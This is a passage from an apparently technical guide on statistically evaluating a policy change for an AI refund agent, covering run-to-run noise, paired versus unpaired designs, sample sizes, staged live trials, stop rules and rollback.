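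The closer a true rate is to the limit, the more episodes a decision takes. Zhao and colleagues drew random subsets of the live runs for their two refuse-and-continue policies, which had harm rates of 28.8% and 16.5% against a limit of 25%. Subsets of 1,114 tasks per policy led to the right decision on both policies only 56% of the time, compared with 92% for subsets of 2,232 tasks.

### Chance differences between runs

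Two runs of the same task can end differently even under the same policy, so an analyst who attributes every difference to the policy will find effects that do not exist.

Sankar and colleagues found a clear example when they compared refusals with and without an explanation. Their largest model solved 43 of the 278 tasks only with bare refusals and 30 only with explained ones. This difference does not show that explanations do harm. They cannot have caused 35 of the 43 failures, because the agent never received a refusal in those runs.

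In 51 of the 73 tasks with different results, neither run contained a refusal. The other 22 split 13 to 9, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. The 51 tasks made up 70% of the apparent evidence but can contribute only noise, so they can be set aside for the same reason as the shop's unflagged episodes.

Benchmarks for coding agents show how large this noise can be. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents that repair software for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. An agent's score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The variation remained even when they set the models to always choose the most likely next word. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

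To measure the noise, the shop can run the old policy twice on the same tasks and count how often the two runs disagree. Gonuguntla used similar controls in the experiment on switching models partway through a task. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in about three-quarters of cases in both directions. Without any switch, the first action still differed in 35% of cases in one direction and 6% in the other, so nearly half of the apparent effect in the noisier direction was measurement error.

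The number of discordant pairs can be misleading on its own. If a quarter of the shop's flagged tasks end in harm under the old policy, independently in each run, two runs of the old policy will disagree in 37.5% of pairs, more than the 30% the shop expects when it compares the old policy with the new one. Discordant pairs from two runs of the same policy should split about evenly between the runs, while a real effect makes the split uneven.

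Some of the noise is avoidable. Zhao and colleagues ran 1,200 tasks with an enforced policy and compared each outcome with the one they had worked out from the log and reruns of the same task. They used the same random seeds and a server setting that keeps other requests from affecting the model's output, and the harm outcome differed in only one task. A shop that rents its model from a provider may not be able to control the seeds or the server setting, and neither would remove the variation in what real customers say.

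**More tasks or more runs.** *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* separates two sources of variation: some tasks are harder than others, and an agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. Repeating each task reduces only the second kind of variation. The shop would learn no more from ten runs of the lamp case than from one if every run ended in harm, but it would learn little from a single run if half of them did.

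If the shop wants an average over all customers, new tasks are therefore usually more useful than repeats, but it may not have enough suitable ones. It also needs repeats to learn about a particular case. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured how much coding agents varied on one task and estimated that detecting the effect of a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version. Telling apart agents that used the same model would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

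The analysis should not treat repeated runs of one task as independent tasks. Zhao and colleagues' airline experiment had 1,200 pairs of runs but only 50 tasks. They calculated the usual confidence interval and a second one by resampling whole tasks with all their runs. The two intervals were almost the same in that case, but if a policy helped with a few tasks and harmed others, the usual interval could be much too narrow.

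### When pairing gains nothing

Pairing makes a comparison more precise only if the two outcomes in a pair tend to go together. If *X* is the outcome under the old policy and *Y* the outcome under the new one, the variance of their difference is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*).

Pairing reduces the variance only when the last term, the covariance, is positive. This happens when tasks that end badly under one policy also tend to end badly under the other.

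In the extreme case, shown by Hagverdiyev's results, the restrictive policies never let a harmful request through. *Y* was therefore always zero, so Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) whether or not the runs are paired. Hagverdiyev checked this by simulating 10,000 evaluations from the recorded decisions. With one draw per scenario, the average errors of the paired and unpaired designs differed by less than 0.02 percentage points.

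Small experiments can still make one design look better. In a separate test with six banking and calendar tasks, Hagverdiyev found that a restrictive policy reduced successful attacks by 58 percentage points in paired runs (confidence interval 25 to 92) and by 33 points in independent runs (8 to 67). With so few tasks, the intervals are wide and overlap, so the results are not evidence that pairing works better.

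This case would arise if the refund shop removed the refund tool altogether. The agent could then pay no refunds, so the harm rate as the shop defines it would be zero, and the log already contains the old rate. A paired comparison of harm would waste runs. The shop still wouldn't know how many customers would get their problem solved without the tool.

Pairing also gains nothing for the flagged refund tasks if their outcomes under the two policies are independent, as the calculation above assumes. The shop would need 102 pairs, compared with about 100 tasks in each of two unpaired groups. The large saving in the table comes from excluding tasks the rule doesn't affect. If the new policy led to harm only in tasks where the old one did too, about 50 pairs would be enough. The true number is probably between 50 and 102, because a persistent fraudster is a risk under both policies.

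Pairing always controls for the task, whereas randomisation does so only on average. In a paired comparison, both policies face the same requests, so a difference cannot arise because one group happened to include more fraudsters.

### Limiting the harm a live trial can do

Zhao and colleagues object that a live trial exposes users to the risk the organisation is trying to assess. This is a good reason for the shop to learn all it can from the log, the reruns and the test copies first. It is a weaker reason to avoid a trial altogether, because the shop would often otherwise launch the rule for everybody at once, which exposes more people and makes the effects harder to measure.

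The objection is also stronger for some changes than for others. The refund rule is meant to reduce a harm that already occurs in 2% of episodes, and its main new risk is that honest customers wait longer or leave without their money. Staff can fix most of those cases afterwards. If the shop instead raised its limit or added a store-credit tool, the trial could cause losses that would not otherwise happen.

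An organisation changing permissions for several tools can start with those whose effects staff can undo, such as tools for drafts and bookings, and leave payments and emails until later. The refund shop could delay every payment in the trial by an hour so that staff can cancel obvious mistakes. It would have to delay payments in both groups, or it would be testing the delay as well as the rule.

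*A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes and tests changes to product recommendations. Each round of its live experiments compared 10% of real traffic with a control group of the same size. Wrong payments do more damage than poor recommendations, so the shop might start with 1% for a few days to find technical faults, such as valid codes that the software rejects, and then move to 10%.

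At 100,000 episodes a month, a 10% group would reach 1,650 episodes in about five days. The shop should run the trial longer, since customers may behave differently at weekends, and Bojinov and colleagues note that companies usually run such tests for at least a week. To see whether customers learn to split their requests, the shop needs several weeks.

Before the trial, the shop should set a **stop rule** that says which results would end it early. For example, it could stop once 19 of the first 500 episodes under the new policy have ended in harm. If the true harm rate were at the ceiling of 2%, this rule would stop the trial less than 1% of the time. If the rate were 6.5%, the highest consistent with the log, it would stop the trial more than 99% of the time, usually after about 300 episodes. Similarly, a limit of 95 unsuccessful episodes among the first 500 would protect the success floor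 of 85%.

The stop rule works only if the shop learns of harm quickly, so supervisors would have to review payments within a day. They should use the same standard in both groups, without knowing which policy applied. Otherwise they might count a fair $180 refund that the agent paid in two parts under the new policy as harm, but accept a single $180 payment to a similar customer under the old one.

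If the managers check the figures every day and end the trial as soon as the improvement is significant at the 5% level, they will approve much more than 5% of useless rules. They should either wait for the planned number of episodes or use a method designed for repeated checks.

**Rollback.** Before the rule applies to any customer, the shop should practise switching it off and confirm with a test request that refunds go through again. Switching it off does not help customers who have already left with a fair claim unpaid, so the shop also needs a list of everyone who was refused a refund and someone to contact them. Staff should record how each episode ended before contacting the customer, because otherwise a customer they helped would count as a success for the new policy.

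A rule can reduce harm by making the agent less useful. The shop should therefore state in advance how much task success it would give up, and require evidence that the actual loss is smaller. Finding no significant loss is not enough, because a small trial rarely finds one even when success has fallen. If about 90% of episodes succeed under both policies, the shop needs roughly 1,240 episodes per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of three percentage points with 95% confidence. Ruling out a loss of two points takes about 2,780 per group, nearly as many as the full comparison of harm rates.
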